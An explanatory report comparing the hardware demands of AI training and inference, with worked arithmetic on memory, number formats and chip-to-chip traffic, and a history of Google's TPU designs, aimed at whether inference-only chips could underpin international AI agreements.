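# Hardware differences between AI training and inference, and which of them could keep a chip from training

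## What training does that inference does not

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output depends on the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the data passing through it. Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. Training uses data to adjust the weights, and inference runs the finished model on new inputs without changing them. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) name graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) as the popular data-centre chips for both jobs.

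Work on international agreements has raised the question of whether a chip could be good for inference but useless for training. Governments that wanted to hold back the development of more powerful AI might still want to share existing models, and a chip that could only run models would let one country supply another with AI without the means to develop more. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list inference-only chips as an option, but warn that a determined owner could probably use today's specialised inference chips for training without much effort. Whether a chip that prevents this is possible depends on what training physically requires.

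### One layer, run and trained

A network consists of layers, and most of the work in a layer is a single multiplication, y = Wx, where x is the list of numbers entering the layer, W is the layer's table (or matrix) of weights, and y is the list passed to the next layer. For example, if a tiny layer has a W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and receives the input x = (1, 2), its outputs are 2·1 + 1·2 = 4 and 0·1 + 3·2 = 6. Inference requires little more than this, and the chip can discard x once the next layer has y.

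Training starts with the same forward pass, but the chip keeps x and the corresponding intermediate results (activations) of every other layer. A loss function then compares the final output with the right answer, which for text is the word that actually came next, and returns a number that is larger for worse guesses. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose the error signal reaching the small layer from above is (1, −1). This means raising the layer's first output slightly would raise the loss, and raising the second slightly would lower it.

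Multiplying the error at each output by each input gives the layer's gradient, a table of the same shape as W with the rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). In symbols, dW = dy·xᵀ, and the chip had to keep the activations because this formula uses x. Another multiplication, dx = Wᵀ·dy, carries the error down to the layer below, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, with its rows turned into columns. In the example, dx is (2, −2), and the chip then repeats both calculations for the layer below.

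The simplest optimizer then subtracts a small fraction of each gradient from the corresponding weight. With a fraction of one tenth, W becomes (1.9, 0.8) and (0.1, 3.2), and the same input now produces (3.5, 6.5) instead of (4, 6). The first output has fallen and the second has risen, as intended. Practical optimizers first blend each new gradient into a running average of earlier ones, then use that average to adjust the weights. According to an Nvidia tutorial that describes the whole step in this notation (Micikevičius, 2020), they keep one or two such averages, each as large as the full set of weights and usually in a more precise number format than the rest of the computation. In a less precise format, rounding can erase a small correction to a large number.

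Real training runs put many tokens (words or pieces of words) through the layer together, so x becomes a matrix and the gradients add up over the batch. They also use many chips. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The chips don't need to communicate during the forward pass, but after the backward pass each has a gradient based only on its own data. They must sum these gradients before the update, or the copies will end up with different weights. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind engineers, points out that the chips can synchronize these gradients while still computing gradients for other layers. Slow links therefore don't slow training until the traffic takes longer than the arithmetic.

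Inference also needs fast links, because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Ma and Patterson observe that serving them now takes several chips in frequent communication. Training additionally requires links between copies of the model, since the groups of chips that run those copies have to exchange gradients. In inference, each group answers different users and has no data to exchange with the others.

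The backward pass also contains no unusual operations. Both of its multiplications are of the kind that inference chips are built to perform, so they would be hard to block. Scher and Thiergart say that blocking the backward pass may be impossible because it is mathematically similar to other operations. Training doesn't strictly require storing activations either. A chip could store none and start again from the input for every layer, but the work would then grow with the square of the number of layers. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* describes the usual compromise, which is to keep some activations and recompute the rest.

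### Six operations against two

The standard estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight per token and inference about two. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Passing the error back through Wᵀ takes another multiplication and addition per weight. Computing the gradient takes one more multiplication per weight and an addition to the batch's running total, which brings the count to six. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) derive the count from a single weight in the same way in a University of Washington lecture.

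*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the rule as 2N for the forward pass and 6N for training, where N is the number of weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used the same factors to estimate training compute, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still does.

The rule is approximate. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the backward pass usually takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. In the first layer the two take the same amount, because there is no layer below to receive an error. With small batches the ratio can reach three to one. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, only the active weights count. The rule also leaves out attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. How To Scale Your Model puts the ratio of attention to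 the other multiplications at T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model. At a width of about 8,000, attention takes more computation than the rest only when the text is longer than about 64,000 tokens. A chip that recomputes all its activations in effect performs the forward pass twice, which raises the rule's factor from six to eight.

None of this is much of an obstacle. Any owner of inference chips could easily handle three times the computation per token, and pretraining is enormous because of the number of tokens. How To Scale Your Model calculates that training Meta's Llama 3 70B takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 operations × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens). At a third as many operations per token, the model uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a thousand-token answer. The training run therefore equals about 45 billion such answers,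 which a big inference fleet would produce in time.

### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

Inference has two phases that put very different demands on a chip. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt. All its tokens are available from the start and can go through each layer together, so each weight fetched from memory serves hundreds or thousands of tokens. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chip must fetch all the active weights again for each token, using each weight once. It also reads the KV cache, a record of the text so far, which prefill creates and each new token extends. Without this cache, the chip would have to process the entire text again for each new token.

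Computation limits prefill, and memory bandwidth limits decode. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* derives the batch size at which the limit changes. With two-byte weights, a batch of B tokens requires roughly B operations for each byte of weights the chip fetches. Google's TPU v5e can perform about 240 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle part of the time when a batch has fewer than 240 tokens. An ordinary prompt exceeds 240 tokens on its own, but decode reaches that batch size only when about 240 requests run at once. Each request also has its own KV cache, so attention stays bandwidth-bound at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

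*FengHuang* (2025) reports that, for the language model Qwen3, decode moves about 100 times as much data per operation as prefill. However, *SPAD* (2025) shows that prefill becomes more sensitive to memory bandwidth when prompts are very short (64 tokens, for instance) or very long, and that large batches shift decode towards being limited by computation.

Like prefill, training processes large batches of whole texts whose tokens are all known in advance. This similarity matters because prefill and decode are starting to use different hardware. According to *HyPAIC* (2026), large data centres commonly run them on separate machines, and *SPAD* proposes separate chips. A prefill chip would have the large arithmetic capacity useful for training. A decode chip could work with much less, which would make it slow at training but would not by itself prevent it from training.

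### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Everything described so far applies fully to pretraining, which starts from random weights and runs the training step over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with far less data. If it changes all the weights, each step has the same requirements as in pretraining. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that this full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model.

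Training an adapter takes less computation and memory than updating W itself. An adapter leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA and only B and A change. Training then no longer has to compute the large gradient dW, and slightly more than two thirds of the operations remain. Gradients and optimizer state shrink to the size of the adapter, and the hardware need only be a little larger than for inference. Training still needs the backward pass, however. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, stresses that the error has to travel through the frozen model to reach adapters in the earlier layers, so activations still have to be stored.

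In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task and learns from their scores. Generating a rollout is inference. Some methods add a reward model, which scores each attempt, and a critic, which estimates at every token how well the attempt is going. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes the forward passes of both in its accounting. Even without them, generating each token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six. Inference is therefore a quarter of the arithmetic if every rollout is used once for learning, and more if the developers discard some. A chip that could not train could still do this inference for chips that can.

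Thinking Machines found that even the smallest possible adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The company's explanation is that a score carries very little information. At one bit per attempt, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million adjustable numbers. Adapters fall behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets, such as those used in pretraining. The reinforcement-learning experiments used models of about 8 billion weights, so the result may not hold for frontier models, but it is reason enough to doubt that a barrier to pretraining would also stop reinforcement learning.

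### Four differences and three grades of barrier

Four differences in hardware follow from the training step.

| What training needs | Why | What inference needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritable weights | The optimizer changes them at every step | Fixed weights, with writable memory for the KV cache |
| Extra memory | Activations, gradients and optimizer state | One copy of the weights, plus the KV cache |
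| Finer number formats | Small updates must survive rounding | Coarser formats, in many cases |
| Fast links across many chips | Gradient synchronization between copies of the model | Fast links only among the chips that share a copy |

Number format is the weakest distinction in the table. Scher and Thiergart doubt that precision can reliably separate training from inference, since developers have already trained large models in low-precision formats.

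Hardware differences can hinder training to very different degrees. A *missing capability* is a function that the chip physically lacks and that nobody can add without making a new chip. For example, a chip with its weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes in the wiring, would have no way to update them. A *lock* uses software, firmware or a fuse to disable a function that the chip has, and it works only until someone finds a way around it. Firmware that blocks training code is an example. A *cost penalty* leaves training possible but makes it slower or more expensive by some factor, as slow links between chips do. Whether a cost penalty would stop someone from training depends on the size of the factor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a state determined to cheat could afford to make its training 20 percent more expensive.

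The grade can also depend on the kind of training. A chip with its main weights in mask ROM lacks the capability to pretrain a new model. But its owner might still train an adapter on it if the chip also has some writable memory and circuits that can multiply by the transposed weights as well as the originals.

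## The differences in numbers: memory, precision and data traffic

Meta has published the architecture of its Llama 3 models and many details of how it trained them. This information is enough to calculate how much memory the models need in training and inference, and how much data the chips have to exchange.

### Sixteen bytes for each weight

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Microsoft, sets out the usual accounting of training memory. It assumes mixed precision, in which the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers (two bytes each) and the optimizer uses 32-bit numbers (four bytes each). It also assumes the popular optimizer Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the gradient's square. At each step Adam changes a weight w to w − η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents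 division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights steps of similar size even when their gradients differ greatly. Under these assumptions, the chips hold five numbers for every weight.

| Number held for each weight | Bytes | For 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, as the forward and backward passes use it | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradient | 2 | 140 GB |
| High-precision copy of the weight | 4 | 280 GB |
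| Average of the gradient (m) | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of its square (v) | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Inference needs only the first of these five numbers. A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B takes 140 GB to run and eight times as much to train. Running it with the weights rounded to 4 bits takes 35 GB, a thirty-second of what training takes. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion weights take up 3 GB. All five numbers take up 24 GB, and with everything else that training stores, the model could not be trained on a 32 GB GPU.

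The total memory needed varies with the training method. Meta added up and exchanged gradients in 32-bit (four-byte) numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). With gradients of that size, the total is 18 bytes per weight, or 1,260 GB for 70 billion weights.

No single chip has to hold all of this. Nvidia says its Blackwell Ultra GPU has up to 288 GB of memory, so one can run the 70-billion-weight model in 16 bits and four can hold its training state, with 32 GB to spare. In plain data parallelism, every chip keeps its own copy of all five numbers for every weight, but Rajbhandari and colleagues divide them among the chips. Without adding any communication, dividing the three 32-bit numbers cuts the memory needed per chip by up to a factor of four, and dividing the gradients as well cuts it by up to a factor of eight. If the 16-bit weights are also divided, the memory needed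 per chip falls in proportion to the number of chips, but communication rises by 50 percent. With 64 chips, each holds 17.5 GB of the 1,120 GB.

An inference chip's small memory therefore does not prevent its owner from training with it. The owner needs more chips, and these may have to exchange more data, which would put more load on the links between them.

### Activations

Activations come on top of the training state, and their size depends on how much text the chips process at once. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for the bytes they take up in one layer:

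s·b·h·(34 + 5·a·s/h)

Here s is the length of each text in tokens, b the number of texts, h the width of the model and a its number of attention heads (attention mechanisms that work side by side in each layer). The 34 covers the inputs of the layer's multiplications and a few smaller items. The other term covers the tables in which each head relates every token to every other, and the size of these tables grows with the square of the text's length.

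Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 heads. For one text of 8,192 tokens, the bracket is 34 + 320 = 354, which gives 23.8 GB per layer and about 1,900 GB for the model. A single text would need more memory than the whole training state. The figure is an estimate because Korthikanti and colleagues worked from the layers of GPT-style models, and Llama's differ in some details.

Almost all of this memory use is avoidable. The chips can discard the attention tables and recalculate them during the backward pass, which removes the second term and leaves 183 GB. Or they can keep only the input of each layer and recalculate everything else, which reduces the bracket to 2 and the total to 10.7 GB, less than a hundredth of the original.

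Korthikanti and colleagues timed both methods on one layer of a 22-billion-weight model. The forward and backward passes together took 19.6 milliseconds with all activations stored, 20.9 when the chips recomputed the attention tables, and 27.2 when they recomputed the whole layer. Recomputing the whole layer, which saves the most memory, thus took 39 percent longer than storing everything. Developers can also reduce activation memory by having a chip process a few texts at a time and add up the gradients before it updates the weights. Limited memory for activations therefore slows training only modestly.

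### The cache that inference needs

Inference has its own growing use of memory, the KV cache, which holds two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in every layer. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Tejinder Singh, 2026) gives its size per token as 2 × layers × key/value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 key/value heads with 128 numbers each, so in 16-bit precision (2 bytes per number) the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB.

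The cache for one conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, takes up 42 GB. The caches for 27 such conversations take up about 1,132 GB, more than the 1,120 GB of training state. With the 140 GB of weights included, 24 conversations are enough to exceed the training state. Shorter texts can also use this much memory, because efficient decode requires about 240 simultaneous requests, whose caches would fill 1,120 GB at about 14,000 tokens each.

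When the chips recompute whole layers in training, they keep two bytes for each of 8,192 numbers in each of 80 layers. These activations take up 1.31 MB per token, exactly four times the size of the cache. However, a training chip can discard them after the backward pass, while an inference chip has to keep the cache for as long as the conversation lasts.

The comparison depends on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB of cache per token, but DeepSeek-V3 needs only 70 KB because it stores a compressed summary in place of full keys and values. *KV-LTM* (2026) works out about 8 KB per token for Kimi-Linear, a 48-billion-weight model in which only 7 of 27 layers keep a growing cache and the others keep a store of fixed size. At 16 bytes per weight, this model's training state would take up 768 GB, as much as the caches of roughly 740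 conversations of 128,000 tokens each, or somewhat fewer with the fixed stores included. Owners can also shrink the cache by storing it at 8 bits or less. For such models, training does need more memory than inference, and a cap on memory would burden training far more.

Training and inference need the same kind of memory. During inference, a chip writes each entry of the key-value cache once and reads it again for every later token. During training, it reads and rewrites the optimizer state once per step. Both require memory that the chip can write to at any time, so removing it to prevent training would also prevent the chip from running a conversation. The optimizer state can sit in slower memory, since the chip needs it only once per step. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving data between the GPU and its host computer took up to half of the training time, which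 would at most double the length of a run.

### An update too small to register

A quarter of the 1,120 GB is a 32-bit copy of weights that the chips already hold in 16 bits. The copy reduces rounding error. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent are far apart. The next number above 1.0 is 1.0078 (1 + 1/128), and the next below is 0.9961 (1 − 1/256).

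If a weight is 1.0 and the optimizer adds 0.001, the exact result is 1.001. That is closer to 1.0 than to 1.0078, the next number the format can represent, so ordinary rounding to the nearest number gives 1.0 again. After a thousand such updates, the weight is still 1.0 when it should be 2.0. Subtracting 0.001 also has no effect, because 0.999 is closer to 1.0 than to 0.9961, the next number down.

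If the chip adds the updates to a 32-bit copy of the weight, none of them is lost, because 32-bit numbers near 1.0 are only about a ten-millionth apart. The copy moves to 1.001, 1.002, 1.003 and then 1.004. The BF16 weight used in the forward pass stays at 1.0 for the first three updates. The fourth takes the copy past the midpoint between 1.0 and the next BF16 number, so the weight in the next forward pass becomes 1.0078.

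Stochastic rounding solves the problem without the copy. The chip rounds the exact result x up or down at random, and the probability of rounding up is (x − lower)/(upper − lower), where lower and upper are the representable numbers on either side of x. The value 1.001 lies 12.8 percent of the way from 1.0 to 1.0078, so the weight rises to 1.0078 with a probability of 12.8 percent and otherwise stays at 1.0. The average outcome is exactly 1.001. After 100 updates the expected value is the correct 1.1, with a typical random error of about 0.03. Over n additions, the error of stochastic rounding grows with the square root of n, while the error of rounding to nearest can grow with n, according to the survey *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* by El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026).

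Most real weights are much smaller than 1.0, but so are the updates, and whether an update survives rounding depends on its size relative to the weight. Shubham Singh (2026) calculates in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that BF16 with nearest rounding loses every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight. Singh then fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small model that controls robots, with all its trainable weights in BF16 and no 32-bit copy. At the default learning rate, rounding erased between 79 and 99 percent of the updates.

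The damage was smaller than those percentages suggest. Singh compared keeping the 32-bit copy with a popular training recipe that holds nearly all the trainable weights in BF16. On simulated object-handling tasks, the copy raised SmolVLA's success rate from 59.3 to 69.5 percent. For π0.5, a robot model with about 4 billion weights, it raised the rate from 89.0 to 97.7 percent. At a learning rate ten times lower, the copy raised the rate from 4.3 to 49.3 percent for SmolVLA and from 5.1 to 80.9 percent for π0.5. The models could therefore learn without the copy if the learning rate was high enough, but these were short fine-tuning runs on fairly small models, and pretraining a large one might suffer more.

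*Mixed Precision Training* (2017), which proposed keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, reports that some networks do not need the copy, but that one lost 80 percent of its accuracy, in relative terms, when the optimizer updated 16-bit weights directly.

Leaving out 32-bit arithmetic probably would not keep a chip from training. In *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that nearest rounding did little harm in the forward and backward passes but reduced accuracy in the weight update. When they stored everything in 16 bits and used stochastic rounding for the update, accuracy matched that of 32-bit training in five of seven applications. Kahan summation closed the remaining gaps. It keeps a second 16-bit number for each weight to record what rounding has cut off, and adds it back at the next step. This doubles the memory for the weights but needs no 32-bit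 storage or random numbers.

Zamirai and colleagues also point out that ordinary 16-bit multiplication units already add up their products in 32-bit accumulators. These take up little of the chip, and long matrix multiplications would be inaccurate without them. A designer who removed them to hinder training would risk damaging inference as well.

Leaving out stochastic rounding would do even less to keep a chip from training. El Arar and colleagues list it as a hardware feature of Nvidia's B200 and B300, AMD's MI300 and Google's Ironwood TPU, among others, but software can do the same job by adding random digits to the part of the number that will be dropped and then cutting that part off. Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025) did this in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* with almost no loss of speed. They kept the weights, gradients and both of Adam's averages in BF16, which halves memory use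 from 16 bytes per weight to eight.

The owner could also run the optimizer, the part of training that is sensitive to precision, on an ordinary processor next to the inference chip. The optimizer needs only a dozen or so operations per weight at each step, so this processor could perform them in full precision if the gradients can reach it quickly enough. The forward and backward passes need far more. In the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B, each step covered about 16.8 million tokens, which at six operations per token comes to about 100 million operations for each weight.

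### Gradients and tokens

Training and inference differ far more in the data traffic between groups of chips than in memory or precision. Scher and Thiergart estimate this difference for Llama 3.1 405B in a hypothetical data centre divided into pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. Meta used groups of this size for most of the model's pretraining, with one copy of the model in each group.

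Their figure for training starts from the size of the gradients, which is 810 GB at 16 bits for each of 405 billion weights (Scher and Thiergart give 812). After every step, each pod has to send its own gradients and receive the average of everyone's. A step takes about 6.2 seconds, which agrees with Meta's figures: six operations × 405 billion weights × 16.8 million tokens, divided among 16,384 GPUs that each perform 400 trillion operations per second. With either total, each pod's link has to carry 131 GB per second in each direction.

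During inference, only text has to enter and leave the pod. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any of them. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second. Scher and Thiergart scale this up to 40,000 tokens per second for 128 GPUs, or 85 KB per second. Generating text is slower and takes only 17 KB per second. 131 GB is about 1.5 million times as much as 85 KB.

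The ratio is so large because a pod exchanges a number for every weight in the model after processing comparatively few tokens. In Meta's run, each pod processed 16 texts of 8,192 tokens per step, about 131,000 tokens, and then exchanged 405 billion gradients, or about three million per token. Processing twice as many tokens before each exchange would halve a pod's traffic per token.

Existing data centres can easily carry the larger of the two flows. Meta's GPUs had links of 400 gigabits per second each, or 6,400 GB per second for a pod of 128, so 131 GB per second is about 2 percent of their capacity. With the 32-bit gradients that Meta exchanged, the share would be 4 percent. The ratio of 1.5 million thus describes how slow a link could become before it interfered with inference, and an owner with ordinary links would not notice the difference between the two flows.

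Scher and Thiergart call their figures illustrative and list many sources of error. The most important is the speed of inference, which they extrapolated from 16 GPUs to 128. Their estimate has held up well for the same model. Nvidia reported a record of 224 tokens per second per GPU in 2025, which comes to 61 KB per second for a pod. Mixture-of-experts models have fewer active weights and are much faster. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that read 52,300 tokens per second on every eight H100 GPUs. At 17 bits per token, 128 of these GPUs would take in 1.8 MB per second, about 21 times the estimate of 85 KB. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, Nvidia reached 2.49 million tokens per second in 2026 with 288 newer GPUs running DeepSeek-R1. That comes to 2.4 MB per second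 for 128 of them.

Both figures are well above the limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second that Scher and Thiergart derive from their calculation. Two things reduce the conflict. Scher and Thiergart think text can probably be compressed to less than one bit per token, and at one bit the 2.4 MB would shrink to about 140 KB. A mixture-of-experts model would also have shorter training steps, so its gradient traffic would rise along with its token traffic. But images and video could need much more capacity than text, and a fixed limit would have to allow for them or exclude them.

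The training figure in the ratio is even less certain, because it assumes that every pod exchanges complete gradients after every step. Scher and Thiergart think it likely that pods could exchange them a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which would cut the requirement from 131 GB to 13.1 MB per second. That is only about 150 times their figure for tokens. It is also less than six times the traffic of the fast DeepSeek system before compression, though this comparison is rough because the models are so different.

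Pipeline parallelism avoids exchanging gradients. Each pod holds only some of the model's layers and updates them itself. The pods pass activations forward and error signals back, and each of these contains as many numbers per token as the model is wide. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 16,384 two-byte numbers, or about 33 KB per token in each direction, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. The ratio is then roughly 15,000 (Scher and Thiergart cautiously say at least 1,000), which is a hundredth of the ratio for gradients.

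Calculations like these apply only to a specified algorithm, and a modified one may need far less. For example, pods could exchange gradients just once every hundred steps, but only training experiments can show whether the model would still learn well.

In reinforcement learning, training chips could send much less data than a simple count of the weights suggests. After each update, the chips that generate rollouts need the new weights, which total 140 GB for a 70-billion-weight model in 16 bits. But most updates are too small to change a BF16 weight immediately. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that more than 99.4 percent of a 1.5-billion-weight model's BF16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though the optimizer kept a 32-bit copy. The training chips could therefore send only the weights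 that had changed. If the same share held for 70 billion weights, that would be less than 1 GB, plus a list of their positions.

The rounding behind this saving also impairs learning. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that the model generating the rollouts lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer. When they used unbiased methods such as stochastic rounding to produce the BF16 weights, and trained on exactly those weights, accuracy rose by 6.1 percentage points on average. With these methods, more of the weights change at each step, so more data has to be sent.

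## What designers leave out of inference chips

Every multiplier, wire and memory cell takes up chip area and draws power, so engineers designing a chip for a single job have good reason to omit whatever that job doesn't need. Inference chips therefore show which parts of training hardware their designers thought they could do without. These engineers wanted cheaper inference and had no reason to make training impossible, so a designer with that aim could leave out more.

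Google makes the best starting point, since it has built chips for both jobs for about a decade.

### TPU v1: weights that travel one way

In 2013, Google projected that it would have to double its data centres to handle speech recognition if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip Google built in response, TPU v1, which entered service in 2015. It handled only inference, and Google bought GPUs for training.

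The core of the chip is a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers for 8-bit integers. Training at the time used floating-point numbers, whose exponent lets them represent both very large and very small values. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit integers can take 1/6 of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and integer addition can take 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area. The chip still adds up its products in 32-bit accumulators, so inference hardware had high-precision accumulation from the beginning.

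TPU v1 stores its weights in 8 GB of ordinary memory chips next to the processor. The host server writes them there, and the TPU can only read them into its matrix unit, because none of its dozen or so instructions writes results back to this memory. Intermediate results go into a separate 24 MB buffer on the chip, and a fixed circuit applies the simple functions between one layer's multiplication and the next. TPU v1 has a connection to its host but no links to other TPUs.

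These omissions nearly rule out training, but in principle an owner could still train with the chip if the host did the missing work. After each step, the host would calculate the new weights and write them into the weight memory. It would also store a transposed copy of the weights there, so that the chip could carry the error back through each layer (dx = Wᵀ·dy). The weight gradient (dW = dy·xᵀ) is harder to compute because the matrix unit can multiply streamed data only by a table from the weight memory, and both factors of the gradient are results the chip has just computed. The host would have to read one of them out and write it into the weight memory as if it were a table of weights.

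The owner would also have to fit the gradients into 8-bit integers, or into 16-bit integers at a quarter of the speed, and send all this data over a fairly slow connection. Training this way would still be possible, but so slow that nobody would choose it.

### What Google added for training

Google's second chip, TPU v2, went into service in 2017 and could train models. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why training was harder to design for than inference. The backward pass adds computation, including derivatives. Training also needs more memory, a wider numerical range than 8-bit integers offer, and closer coordination between chips. The chip also has to be more programmable, because researchers keep trying new optimizers and other methods.

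The slides then show, step by step, how TPU v1 was changed into TPU v2. The designers replaced the fixed circuit between layers with a general vector unit, which can do many kinds of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so it can handle derivatives and optimizers. They merged the separate buffers into one memory. They also moved the main memory connection, which had led straight into the matrix unit, so that the chip could write its results to main memory without going through the host. Finally, they made the matrix unit able to transpose a table as it loads, which is necessary for multiplying by Wᵀ.

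To increase speed, Google also replaced ordinary memory with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and gave each TPU four links of about 500 gigabits per second, which connected 256 TPUs into a pod. Norrie and colleagues report that a single TPU v2 would have taken 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models.

TPU v2 also introduced the BF16 format. Jouppi explained in a later talk that Google's software already saved space by cutting 32-bit numbers to their first 16 bits, which keeps the whole exponent but drops most of the significant digits. The existing 16-bit standard had too small a range. With BF16 inputs and 32-bit accumulation, the new chip could match the existing software's results using smaller multipliers than 32-bit inputs would have needed.

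TPU v3 (2018) scaled up TPU v2 without adding new functions. It had twice as many matrix units and twice the memory, ran at a clock rate about 30 percent higher, and came in pods of 1,024 chips.

Some of these additions would have helped inference just as much. Google first used HBM in its training chip, but in 2017 Jouppi and colleagues found that memory bandwidth already limited four of the six applications they tested on its inference chip, TPU v1. They calculated that a GPU's faster memory would have tripled the speed the chip achieved.

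### TPUv4i: an inference chip that kept floating point

For the fourth TPU generation, Google again designed a chip specifically for inference, the TPUv4i. The chip kept both BF16 and 32-bit floating point instead of going back to integers alone, and *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi and colleagues, 2021) explains why it did so "despite aiming at inference".

One reason was quality. Early in the work on TPU v1, Google's application developers said they could accept a 1 percent loss of quality from rounding to 8-bit integers, but they had changed their minds by the time the chip arrived. The paper suggests this may have been because the models had improved, and an extra percentage point of error matters more when the error rate is 12 percent than when it is 40. Converting a model to integers also delayed its release, and some applications never worked well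 with integers.

The other reason was compatibility. Google wanted a model to behave the same on a new chip as on the old ones, which is easiest if both use the same formats. The TPUv4i can also calculate with 8-bit integers, but only so that applications already converted for TPU v1 could move over easily. TechInsights' *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details* notes that competing inference chips emphasize integers instead.

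The TPUv4i adds products in groups of four before adding each group to the running total. This took 40 percent less area and 25 percent less power than adding them one by one. It also rounds less often, so the result is slightly more accurate.

Google developed the TPUv4i, an inference chip, alongside TPU v4, a training chip, and used the same core in both. In *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, Jouppi and Swing (2023) call TPU v4 a "superset" of the TPUv4i. It has two cores instead of one, twice the HBM, and links that form a three-dimensional grid instead of a two-dimensional one. TechInsights attributes the TPUv4i's single core to cooling, because a smaller chip could be cooled by air while the training chip needed liquid. Training on TPUv4i chips would therefore have taken about twice as many chips as training on TPU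 v4, with a less capable network, but each core would have had all the same functions.

### TPU 8t and TPU 8i

The distinction between the two kinds of chip then became even less clear. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, as a turn towards inference. But Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, count the same chip as the fifth generation of training TPUs. In *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood*, Google engineers Liang and Mehta give advice on training with the chip's 8-bit floating-point format and report that the resulting models are statistically similar in quality to those trained in BF16.

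In April 2026, Google announced two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, presented them as separate architectures. But according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), both chips "support the full AI lifecycle". Google intends TPU 8t for large-scale pretraining, and TPU 8i for both serving models and the training that follows pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (known as post-training).

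| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chips in a pod | 9,600 | up to 1,024 active |

TPU 8i has more memory of every kind than the training chip, TPU 8t, because decode fetches so much data for each token, but it can do a fifth less arithmetic per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, a training run would take 25 percent longer on 8i chips than on the same number of 8t chips. That is close to the 20 percent surcharge that Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state could afford.

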